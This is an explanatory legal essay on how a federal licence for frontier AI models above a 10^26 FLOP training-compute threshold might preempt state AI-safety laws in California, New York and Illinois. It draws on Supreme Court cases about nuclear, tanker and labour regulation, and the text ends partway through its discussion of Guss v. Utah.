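# What state AI law a federal frontier licence would displace when coverage depends on a compute or capability threshold

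## How a federal licence could displace state AI law, and what the threshold measures

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds the judges of every state to follow them. Congress has preempted state law in banking, aviation, drug regulation and many other fields. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, usually called frontier models, but Congress had enacted none by early December 2026.

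Under one recurring proposal, the developer of a sufficiently powerful model would need a licence from a federal agency before releasing it, and perhaps before training it. Developers of weaker models would not need one. Such a licence would probably displace some state law, but it is hard to tell how much, because Congress would have regulated only models above a numerical threshold.

### Three kinds of preemption

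Congress sometimes displaces state law explicitly, which is called express preemption. The Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 made it unlawful to hire someone known to lack permission to work in the country, and one clause bars states from punishing employers for the same thing "other than through licensing and similar laws". Disputes about express preemption are mostly about wording. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), Kansas had prosecuted workers instead of employers, and the Supreme Court found that the clause plainly did not apply because it mentions those who employ or recruit, but not employees.

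Even if Congress writes a narrow preemption clause, or none, a court may still find that federal law preempts state law by implication. *Federal Preemption* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) explains that conflict preemption covers state laws that nobody could obey without breaking federal law, and state laws that obstruct what Congress set out to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a verdict that made airbags compulsory would have undone that choice. Her claim therefore failed, even though the federal statute's preemption clause did not cover it.

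Field preemption is broader. It applies where Congress has regulated an area so pervasively, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that states may add nothing, not even a rule that agrees with the federal one. The Congressional Research Service lists alien registration, nuclear safety and locomotive equipment among the fields the Court has recognised. Because even a harmless state law is displaced, the only remaining dispute is where the field ends. In *Kurns v. Railroad Friction Products* (2012), the family of a railroad machinist who had died of an asbestos disease sued the companies that made the parts he had worked on. The family argued that the federal field covered locomotives in use on the line but not those in the repair shop. The Court defined the field as locomotive equipment, wherever it was, which defeated claims that would have gone to trial under the family's definition.

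*Garcia* supplies the current test for implied fields, which is demanding. Three people without permission to work had put other people's Social Security numbers on tax-withholding forms, and Kansas convicted them under its ordinary fraud and identity-theft laws. A judge of the Kansas Supreme Court thought that Congress had occupied the field of false documents used by unauthorized aliens to seek work, which would have covered the prosecutions. Justice Breyer, in a dissent that the Drug and Device Law Blog (2020) quotes, would have overturned the convictions because he thought Congress had occupied "the narrow field of policing fraud committed to demonstrate federal work authorization". Justice Alito, writing for a majority of five, reasoned from the statute that the federal verification system exists to establish that a person may lawfully work. Tax forms are not part of that system, so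 lying on them fell outside anything Congress had reserved to itself.

A party who claims that federal law occupies a field must therefore identify that field in the text and structure of the federal statute. It is not enough that the subject seems naturally national, or that state and federal law overlap. Overlap, Alito wrote, "does not even begin to make a case for conflict preemption". He was addressing conflict, but it would be odd if overlap too weak to show a conflict could show that Congress had closed a whole area to the states. The Court has not always been this strict. A SCOTUSblog commentary observed that the majority in *Arizona v. United States* (2012) read the same immigration statute so broadly that the Kansas prosecutions would have been preempted if the later majority had followed it faithfully. The Court also has an older presumption that Congress does not displace state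 law unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose", but it has applied the presumption unevenly in recent years and no longer applies it to express preemption clauses.

### The nuclear model

People who propose an AI licensing agency usually have the Atomic Energy Commission in mind. Congress created it in 1946 and from 1954 let it license private companies to build and run reactors. The resemblance is fairly obvious, since nuclear technology came out of weapons research, an accident could hurt people far from the site, and a company needed the consent of one expert body before it started. Nuclear regulation has also preempted state law, because nuclear safety is one of the few fields that courts have held Congress occupies.

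In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote in July 2026 that the industry and the administration might instead converge on something closer to FINRA, the private body that supervises American brokerage firms and is itself overseen by a federal agency. The nuclear cases would be weaker precedent for such a regulator.

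### What 10^26 counts

Most frontier proposals draw their line in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training consists of passing text through the model in small pieces called tokens and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

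C ≈ 6ND

Training compute, C, is about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about four more. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13), or 3 × 10^26 FLOP. With half a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the total is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

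This formula is an approximation. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those N should count only the active ones. The formula also covers only the main training run, but developers now spend a good deal of compute afterwards on reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts at a task and learns from their scores. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, includes this later compute by defining the total as the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Compute used to answer users does not count, although newer reasoning models owe much of their performance to it.

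The figure 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report to the government on models above that threshold. It imposed no licence, and the number was a stopgap until the Commerce Department could define something better. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then draft legislation was already using the number. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), no model on the market had passed the threshold when Biden signed the order, and the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The Center, a think tank sceptical of the current definitions, sees no strong technical basis for the figure.

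### Compute, capability and company size

A compute threshold is convenient because a developer can work out in advance whether a planned model will exceed it. But it measures the effort put into training a model, while legislators care about danger. A capability threshold is based directly on danger, such as whether a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. However, nobody knows whether a model meets that threshold until it exists and someone has tested it, and testers can disagree.

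The European Union combines compute and capability. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A company-size trigger, such as annual revenue above $500 million, doesn't measure how much compute went into a model or how dangerous it is. It spares small firms the cost of compliance, but it can also subject an unchanged model to new legal duties when a larger company buys its developer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that governments still disagree on definitions and scope, and warned that such details have held up legislation before.

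If the licence defines the field that federal law preempts, its trigger also sets the boundary between federal and state authority. That boundary could be a fixed number, a test result or a figure in a company's accounts.

### A threshold licence in statutory text

The clearest early draft of such a licence was S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Senator Mitt Romney and a bipartisan group of four colleagues introduced in December 2024. It expired with that Congress a few weeks later. The bill covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, were accessible to users in the United States, and were either broadly capable or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear matters or hacking.

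A new office in the Commerce Department would set standards for red-teaming (adversarial testing for dangerous behaviour) and design an evaluation. A developer wanting to deploy a covered model would run the evaluation, submit the results and give notice. "Deploy" meant releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to the model outside the developer's custody, which included publishing the weights. The head of the office could then open a review, with 90 days to finish it, and could prohibit deployment if the model posed insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison, and lesser failures to comply could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day.

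Strictly speaking, this is a veto rather than a licence, because a developer could release a model without approval if the office chose not to review it, but the difference is small for most purposes. More importantly, S. 5616 had neither a preemption clause nor a savings clause, which would have preserved specified kinds of state law. Several of the 2026 federal proposals do address state law, in quite different ways. Had S. 5616 passed, a judge would have had only its text and structure to determine which state laws it displaced, and these point in more than one direction. The red-teaming standards covered development and training, but the prohibition applied only to deployment. The office also could not require evaluations for risks outside the five listed, a limit that anyone arguing that the bill displaced state law across a broad field would have had to overcome.

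The office also could not change the threshold on its own. Every two years the Secretary was to recommend changes to the definition, based on what models could do, but these would have taken effect only if Congress enacted them.

### The state laws at stake

California acted first, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes as a condition of signing. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, still found differences that might affect companies subject to both. The legislature's original version had covered distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of stronger ones, and had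 set a floor of $100 million in compute costs. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language, which IAPP's *The new frontier* attributes to a "Sacramento Effect". Illinois became the third state on July 6, 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (AISMA). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers.

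All three laws use the same two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. Anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model is a frontier developer, and must publish a report when releasing a new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a large frontier developer, and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes how the laws differ.

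| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 (AISMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trigger | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Trigger for the heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
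| Independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with the main duties on large developers from 2028 |

In November 2026, while California was still deciding how to implement its law, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argued that the state's choices would matter well beyond its borders. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) goes further and treats the three laws together as a de facto national standard, reasoning that developers will offer their models in those states anyway. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three laws and approves of their general approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

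Three provisions of the Illinois act bear directly on preemption. From January 2027 no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, which is about as near to a licence as any state has come. The engrossed text also lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state's emergency management agency has designated as substantially equivalent. And in a single sentence the legislature barred the state's cities from regulating frontier models, declaring such regulation "an exclusive power and function of the State".

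### Five test laws

To see how much of this a federal licence would displace, suppose Congress requires one for every model above 10^26 FLOP, and a state has, or wants, the following laws.

- (a) A duty to publish safety disclosures about a model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.
- (b) The same duty for a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the federal threshold.
- (c) A duty on companies that operate chatbots to protect the children who use them, whatever the size of the underlying model.
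- (d) A negligence suit for damages against a frontier developer, brought by someone whom its model has harmed.
- (e) A duty to obtain an independent audit of a small model, well below the threshold, whose developer distilled it from a covered one.

The three existing state laws already impose something very close to (a). None of them covers (b), although a state law that borrowed the European figure of 10^25 would. They do not obviously cover (e) either, now that New York has dropped distilled models from its act. An Illinois bill by Representative Daniel Didech, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, offers a template for (c). It would require both frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish child-protection plans, so one statute would regulate both building models and offering them to the public. The negligence suit in (d) requires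 no new legislation. AISMA creates no private right to sue, but it leaves existing remedies intact, and federal law defeated damages claims in both *Geier* and *Kurns*.

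## The view that the field covers only models above the threshold

On one reading, the federal field covers only the models that need a licence. If Congress requires a licence for models above 10^26 FLOP, the states lose their authority over the safety of those models and keep the rest. Law (a), the disclosure duty for a model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, would be displaced. The same duty for a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, law (b), would survive, and so would the audit of a small distilled model in law (e). Because California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26 FLOP as their own trigger, the federal field would still take in nearly everything their frontier laws now regulate.

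Nobody seems to have argued in print that the field preempted by an AI licence would cover only models above the threshold, so defenders of this view would have to rely on cases from other industries. They could argue that Congress set the threshold knowing that developers also train smaller models, and could have set it lower. Courts usually infer a field from pervasive federal regulation, and there would be none below the threshold. A judge who extended the field below the threshold would have to guess what Congress wanted for models it had decided not to license.

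### Virginia's uranium ban

The best precedent for this view is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019). A company wanted to mine the country's largest known uranium deposit, at Coles Hill in Virginia, mill the ore into a concentrate, and store the radioactive tailings nearby. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates milling and tailings storage, but Virginia has banned uranium mining since the early 1980s. The company argued that the Atomic Energy Act preempted the ban and that, since the NRC has no rules on mining, it could then mine as it liked. It lost in both lower courts and then, six to three, in the Supreme Court.

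Justice Gorsuch wrote the lead opinion, which Justices Thomas and Kavanaugh joined. He noted that under the Act, the NRC's authority arises only after uranium's "removal from its place of deposit in nature". Congress had made an exception for federal land, where the NRC may regulate mining, and had authorised the government to buy or condemn private land if it wanted to control mining there. Gorsuch wrote that the U.S. Supreme Court must respect "not only what Congress wrote but, as importantly, what it didn't write", and concluded that Congress had left other uranium mining to the states.

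Gorsuch also reasoned that if the company were right, states could no longer regulate the radiation safety of mining. The NRC had always said it had no power over mining on private land, so nobody would regulate the particular dangers of a uranium mine there. He found it hard to believe that Congress had arranged this through a minor clause in a later amendment. This is the point in his opinion that applies best to AI. An agency with power only over models above 10^26 FLOP could not write safety rules for a model half that size. If the preempted field also included that model, no government could regulate its safety.

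Much of the disagreement among the justices was about motive. The company argued that Virginia had banned mining to prevent milling and tailings storage. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of those activities, unless it agrees otherwise. The company relied on *Pacific Gas and Electric* (1983), in which the Court examined California's reasons for halting new nuclear plants before it upheld the moratorium. Gorsuch thought such an inquiry might be proper for a law about building reactors, which is at the core of federal authority, but not for a law about mining. He wrote that field preemption generally depends on "what the State did, not why it did it". Otherwise, lawyers would question state legislators under oath about their private reasons, and courts might strike down one state's law while upholding an identical law elsewhere.

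Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, agreed with the result and with much of Gorsuch's reading of the Act, but thought his warnings about motive went further than the case required. She wrote in her concurrence that removal from the ground "triggers" federal regulation, and Virginia had banned only an earlier activity. If Congress had not provided for regulating that activity, she saw little basis for holding that federal law displaced a state's rules about it, whatever Virginia's reasons were.

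Ginsburg added that the ban set no safety standards for mills or tailings, and that a mill in Virginia could still have processed ore from North Carolina. She contrasted it with the California law in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which restricted the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Court had struck down that law as an attempt to control how federally inspected slaughterhouses operated. An AI equivalent might be a state law that lets small companies build products on a covered model only if its developer has followed the state's own training rules. The law would formally regulate the small companies, but in practice it would control how a federally licensed developer works.

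Chief Justice Roberts dissented, joined by Justices Breyer and Alito. He complained that Gorsuch had refuted an argument nobody had made, since all the parties accepted that states could regulate the safety of uranium mining. Roberts saw the question as whether a state could use that power with the purpose and effect of regulating milling and tailings, and he thought *Pacific Gas* forbade it. He argued that if only a law's text mattered, states could easily defeat the NRC's decisions indirectly. He pointed out that states had already tried to restrict police and fire services for a nuclear facility and to remove its investors' limited liability.

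The three opinions would probably lead to the same result on a law like (b). A state that requires disclosures about a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP because it is worried about that model resembles a state that regulates mines to protect miners, which even Roberts would have allowed. The opinions would diverge on a state law that restricts small models in order to block large ones. Developers usually train a series of small experimental models before they commit to an expensive training run. Suppose a state bans those experiments because it disagrees with the federal agency's decision to license the large model that follows. Gorsuch's reasoning would uphold the ban because it regulates only small models. Ginsburg's probably would too, since the ban sets no standards for the licensed model. Roberts would have struck it down.

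The fit with AI is imperfect. Congress had written several provisions about mining, including one that stops federal regulators from demanding reports on ore still in the ground. A bill like S. 5616 defines the models it covers and does not mention the rest, and a challenger could argue that this silence means Congress wanted no one to regulate them. Gorsuch also stressed that states had traditionally regulated mining on private land, and they have no comparable history with AI training. But Ginsburg described the Act as "nearly silent" about conventional mining on private land and still found no preemption. A definition that excludes smaller models seems to limit federal coverage about as clearly as the Act's phrase about where uranium is.

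The case's authority is also somewhat uncertain, because no opinion had five votes. Rassenfoss (2020), in *Unstable Elements*, took the outcome as a sign that the Court had become unreceptive to obstacle preemption, the branch of conflict preemption that depends on a federal statute's purposes. SCOTUSblog expected the dispute over legislative motive to return as the Court's membership changed. Rhode Island's lawyers cited the case in a suit against oil companies, arguing in Sher Edling's *Plaintiff-Appellee's Citation of Supplemental Authorities* (2020) that the Clean Air Act had not completely preempted the state's claims. They described Gorsuch as writing for the Court, which overstates his support. But six justices did agree that a state law survives where Congress has left the activity unregulated. And Alito, who dissented, insisted in his majority opinion in *Garcia* less than a year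 later that the field must be found in the federal statute itself.

### The critical-mass line

Uranium in the ground has little in common with a compute threshold, but the Atomic Energy Act also contains a quantity threshold, which looks more like one.

The 1954 Act gave the Atomic Energy Commission exclusive jurisdiction over nuclear materials, and Congress contemplated no significant role for the states (Heflin 2023, *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power*). In 1959 Congress added section 274 (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*), which lets a governor sign an agreement under which the Commission gives up radiation-safety regulation of certain materials and the state takes it over. These materials include special nuclear material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium), but only "in quantities not sufficient to form a critical mass", meaning too little to sustain a nuclear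 chain reaction.

The Commission put numbers on that phrase in the eCFR's *Critical mass* (1962), a rule in the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. The limits are 350 grams of uranium-235 contained in enriched uranium, 200 grams of uranium-233 and 200 grams of plutonium. A site with more than one of these materials must add up the fraction of each limit that it uses, and the total may not exceed 1:

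U-235/350 + U-233/200 + Pu/200 ≤ 1

Suppose a laboratory in a state with an agreement has permission to hold 140 grams of uranium-235, 60 grams of uranium-233 and 40 grams of plutonium. These amounts are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 of their respective limits. The fractions add up to 0.9, so the state regulates the material. If the laboratory wants another 30 grams of plutonium, the plutonium fraction rises to 0.35 and the sum to 1.05, so it needs a federal licence, although it is well under the limit for each material. The rule's own example, 175 grams of uranium-235 with 50 grams of each of the other two, comes to exactly 1 and stays within the limit. The calculation uses the amount that the site has permission to hold at any one time, even if it holds less.

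Section 274 is good evidence that a numerical line can divide authority between the federal government and the states. An inspector can work out the total by hand, and the Commission has not amended the rule since 1965. The rule also counts everything at a site together, which addresses a form of avoidance that most compute thresholds don't address because they usually apply to one model at a time.

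However, a state may regulate the radiation safety of the smaller quantities only under an agreement with the Commission. Before 1959 the radiation safety of any quantity was a federal matter. To obtain an agreement, the governor must certify that the state's programme is adequate, and the Commission must find it adequate and compatible with its own. The Commission can later suspend or end the agreement to protect public health and safety. The critical-mass line therefore limits how much of the federal field the Commission may hand over, but federal authority begins when the material is removed from the ground.

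A model below the threshold is more like ore in the ground than like 150 grams of plutonium if the federal agency never had authority over it. If Congress instead gave an agency authority over all models and let it delegate the smaller ones to the states, section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act would be the closer precedent, and the states would need the agency's consent to regulate those models.

Even below the critical-mass line, an agreement with a state does not affect the NRC's authority to protect national security or to guard against the loss or diversion of special nuclear material. Under the eCFR's *Commission regulatory authority for physical protection*, federal security rules in agreement states apply to quantities above 15 grams. Congress could divide AI regulation in a similar way, leaving disclosures and audits for smaller models to the states while a federal agency set rules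 against the theft of those models' weights.

A dispute over nuclear waste in the early 1990s is closer to the AI question. In July 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced a policy of exempting practices that exposed the public to radiation too low to be of "regulatory concern". It was unclear whether states could still regulate what the NRC had exempted. A letter from the NRC's chairman (1990) discusses two House bills that would have let them do so for low-level waste. The law review article *Below Regulatory Concern* quotes Senator Mitchell, who objected to letting the NRC override states that wanted stronger protection. In the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen, Inc* case, outside parties asked the court to declare that the policy did not preempt state law.

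In 1992 Congress revoked the policy, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Withdraws Below Regulatory Concern Policy Statements* (1993). It also enacted the U.S. Code's *State authority to regulate radiation below level of regulatory concern*, which lets states regulate the disposal of low-level waste that the NRC later exempts. Congress added that the section should not be read as implying preemption of existing state authority.

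Both sides could cite this episode. Congress gave the area below the federal line to the states, but it evidently thought the point uncertain enough to need a statute. The NRC also had authority over the waste and judged that it needed no regulation, which is different from never having had authority. An AI agency that could waive the licence for a particular covered model would raise the same problem, which Congress could avoid with a sentence like the one it wrote in 1992.

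### A physical limit and a chosen number

A nuclear chain reaction cannot sustain itself below a critical mass, so one of the main hazards that justify federal control disappears. No comparable hazard disappears below 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is likely to be about as dangerous as one trained with 1.01 × 10^26, and could be more dangerous if its training method is better. A court might therefore doubt that Congress was concerned only with models above the threshold.

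The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the amount of material needed for a chain reaction depends on its shape, purity and surroundings. A bare sphere of uranium-235 metal needs roughly 50 kilograms, but in a water solution less than one kilogram can be enough. The 350-gram figure is a regulator's cautious choice. Another of the Commission's rules, *Criticality accident requirements* in the eCFR, uses limits at least twice as high: 700 grams of uranium-235, 520 grams of uranium-233 or 450 grams of plutonium.

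Uranium ore is as radioactive just before a miner digs it out as just after, so the line in *Virginia Uranium* did not depend on a physical change in the ore. Gorsuch accepted that a legislative compromise may "seem irrational to an outsider" and enforced it anyway. On that reasoning, a court could treat 10^26 as the boundary even if it did not think the number sensible, although a number that keeps changing would cause other difficulties.

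### The burden on smaller developers

The obvious objection to this view is that it could treat smaller developers worse than larger ones. Suppose one company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and obtains a federal licence, which frees it from state safety rules. A smaller rival trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and needs no licence, but every state is free to regulate it. It might have to publish disclosures in one state, commission an audit in another and meet different deadlines for reporting incidents in each. The rival could escape these rules by making its model more powerful. Training compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so training the same model on about 12 percent more data would take it past the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Congress presumably would not want to give developers a legal reason to cross a threshold meant to identify dangerous models.

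This has some force as a policy argument, but the Supreme Court has tolerated a similar imbalance. Virginia barred a company from mining uranium under private land, while facilities on federal land were, as Ginsburg noted, quoting the court of appeals, "beyond the reach of any state bans". The company's warning that all 50 states might copy Virginia did not persuade her either. Gorsuch would have required anyone who wanted uniform rules to find them in the statute, because a "brooding federal interest" is not enough to displace state law. A larger field also would not put the two AI companies on equal terms, because the smaller one would go from many safety regulators to none while its rival still needed a licence.

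For now, the three state frontier laws do not cover the smaller company's model. Once a federal licence displaced those laws, however, states could quickly start regulating smaller models, because a legislature that still wanted to regulate AI safety could do so only below the federal threshold. Congress could prevent the resulting mix of state rules with an express preemption clause for smaller models. It could also let their developers apply voluntarily for a federal licence, accepting federal supervision in exchange for a single set of rules.

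## The view that the field covers all AI model development

On a second reading of a threshold licence, the field is all AI model development, and Congress has chosen to regulate only part of it. By setting the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, Congress would have decided that developers of larger models need federal permission and that developers of smaller ones should be free to work without it. A state that regulated the smaller models would be overruling the second decision. Congress would therefore not need an express clause to keep states away from smaller models, though including one would be safest.

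The licence would therefore displace law (b), the disclosure duty for a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, along with law (a). It would also displace the audit of a small distilled model in law (e), at least if the auditor examined how the developer made the model. Law (c) would remain in force because it applies to companies that operate chatbots. The negligence suit in law (d) is harder to classify because courts are sometimes less willing to displace damages claims than state regulations.

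The argument is most persuasive as an account of how legislators would choose the threshold. A lower threshold catches more models that might be dangerous, but it also requires more start-ups and university laboratories to go through federal licensing. A committee that settled on 10^26 would have weighed safety against that burden, and a state that regulated at 5 × 10^25 would be weighing them again. The state's choice would also affect the rest of the country, because a developer can't sensibly train a separate model for each state. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, find the case for federal regulation strongest in model development, which has high up-front costs and a national market. However, they were advising Congress on what to regulate, and they thought universal preemption was probably unnecessary for now.

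### Wanting a national standard

The Trump administration has wanted a broad federal field since at least December 2025, when the president signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" on AI. A president cannot displace state law by announcing a policy, so the order directed agencies to look for authority they already had. The Justice Department was to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" ones. The Federal Communications Commission would then consider preempting conflicting state laws with a disclosure standard for AI models.

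According to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), the Commerce Department had not published its evaluation by late June 2026, so the Commission was still waiting. The Justice Department had joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI Act, and the court had blocked enforcement of the Act. But a lawsuit deals with one law at a time, as Jung noted, and the challenger must show that the law is unconstitutional.

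In its four-page National Policy Framework of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development at all, calling development "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* objects that these are reasons for Congress to regulate but don't explain why states can't. The framework also proposed no federal safety evaluation of frontier models before release, so states would have lost their authority over development without a federal licence to replace it.

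Neither document shows that a threshold licence would preempt state law below the threshold. If anything, the request to Congress suggests that the White House did not think existing law was enough.

The Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill by Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The Center would help other agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for AI systems. Jung argues that this would let federal agencies "occupy the entire field of AI regulation" and so preempt state AI laws by implication. If voluntary practices could preempt state laws, a compulsory licence for the largest models presumably could too.

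Jung cites no case for this step, which is hard to defend. Under the *Garcia* test, a best practice that any company may ignore is poor evidence that Congress meant to exclude the states. A state that made the same practice compulsory would not contradict the federal advice. Jung may mean that agencies would later turn the practices into binding rules under their existing powers, but then those rules would preempt state law, each within the limits of the agency's own statute. Jung is more cautious in the broader conclusion that only Congress has the authority for broad preemption and that a patchwork of state laws seems inevitable.

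Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, notes that courts rarely if ever define a field broadly enough to cover every state rule about an important technology. Even under the Atomic Energy Act, many state laws about nuclear plants survived. Bullock thinks preemption should be about as broad as the federal policy that accompanies it, so a federal transparency law for frontier developers might displace state transparency laws for the same companies. Bullock is advising legislators, but a judge who followed this advice would be unlikely to find that a licence for large models displaces state laws on small ones.

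### Penalties that Congress left out

Defending the broad field in court would require cases in which Congress, by regulating one group and leaving another alone, stopped the states from regulating the second. *Arizona v. United States* (2012) is the most recent major one. Arizona had made it a crime for immigrants to fail to carry federal registration papers, and a separate crime for people without work authorization to seek or hold a job. The Supreme Court struck down both provisions, for different reasons.

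Congress had occupied the whole field of registration with a complete federal system, so Arizona could not add its own penalty even for conduct that federal law already punished. On employment, Congress had penalised employers who hired unauthorised workers but had not made it a crime to work without permission. The majority concluded from the history of the 1986 immigration statute that Congress had considered such a crime and decided against it. Arizona's criminal penalty for unauthorised work therefore conflicted with the balance Congress had chosen.

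The employment ruling is the useful one for AI because large developers would be in the position of the employers and small developers in that of the workers. But the Court based that ruling on conflict preemption, so it displaced a particular criminal penalty without barring the states from the whole subject. Congress had also legislated about the workers themselves, who could face removal from the country and prosecution for using false documents. A bill that defined covered models and ignored all others would contain much less evidence that Congress had struck a balance.

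### Oil tankers in Puget Sound

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1978) involved something closer to a licence. Under federal law, the Secretary of Transportation set design standards for oil tankers, inspected the ships and certified those that met the standards. Washington State did not think this was enough to protect Puget Sound. It required tankers of 40,000 to 125,000 deadweight tons (a measure of how much a ship can carry) to have either a tug escort or double bottoms, twin propellers and other safety features, and it banned larger tankers from the Sound.

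The Court struck down the design rules. If the Secretary had certified a tanker as safe, Washington could not exclude it for lacking a safer design. The ruling is good authority for displacing law (a), since a state would similarly be second-guessing a federal judgment about a licensed model, although a disclosure duty is much milder than a ban.

The Court let Washington's tug requirement stand until the Secretary decided whether Puget Sound needed a federal tug rule. The Secretary had the power to require tugs and had announced that a rule was under consideration, but had not yet made that decision.

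The Court struck down the state's size limit on tankers. The Coast Guard, acting for the Secretary, had allowed only one 70,000-ton ship at a time through one narrow strait, and had lowered that figure to about 40,000 tons in bad weather, but it had not banned the largest ships from the Sound. Justice White relied partly on a clause that let states set higher safety standards "for structures only", which implied that they could not do so for ships. He added that even without this clause, the Coast Guard's failure to ban the largest tankers had taken on "the character of a ruling" that no ban was appropriate. Justice Marshall, writing for three justices, agreed that a federal decision not to impose a rule, made after considering it, would bind the states, but he would have upheld this limit.

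A threshold in a statute is at least as deliberate as a Coast Guard traffic rule, as defenders of the broad field could argue. But the Secretary had power over tankers of every size and a duty to weigh many interests before restricting them. Under a licence that begins at 10^26 FLOP, only Congress could have made a comparable decision about smaller models, and a court would want to see where the statute shows that decision.

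### The employers nobody regulated

The best precedent for the broad field is *Guss v. Utah Labor Relations Board* (1957), because it involved a state that tried to regulate a small company below a federal numerical threshold.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces federal law on unions and collective bargaining. Congress gave it authority over unfair labour practices "affecting commerce", and courts read those words to reach as far as Congress's power over interstate trade. The NLRB never had the resources or the wish to take every case. In 1950 it published minimum business volumes, mostly in dollars a year, and said it would decline cases that fell below them. It raised these minimums in July 1954.

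Guss made photographic equipment in Salt Lake City for the Air Force and bought just under $50,000 of materials from outside Utah. The United Steelworkers won an election to represent the workers, then accused the company of unfair practices. Six days after the NLRB raised its standards, its acting regional director declined to issue a complaint. According to *Labor Law*, a case note in the *Michigan Law Review*, the union then took substantially the same charges to Utah's labour board. The state board accepted the case, and Utah's supreme court agreed that it could.

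The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Warren reasoned that the federal statute covered the company whether or not the NLRB chose to act. In 1947 Congress had added a proviso that let the NLRB cede certain cases to state agencies by agreement, provided that state law was consistent with federal law. Warren read this as the only way for a state to obtain authority over those cases, and the NLRB had never managed to reach such an agreement. Utah warned that the ruling would create a "no-man's-land" where no agency or court could act, and Warren accepted that it might. He wrote that Congress had preferred uniformity and was free to change that choice.

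Justice Burton dissented, joined by Justice Clark. He thought Congress had added the proviso only to confirm that the NLRB could make agreements with states. He found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to leave so many workers without any forum, particularly because nearly 40 states had no labour agency in 1947 and could not have used the proviso. Burton argued that when the NLRB declined a case, the state used authority it already had, not authority the NLRB had handed over. The NLRB had filed a brief supporting Utah.

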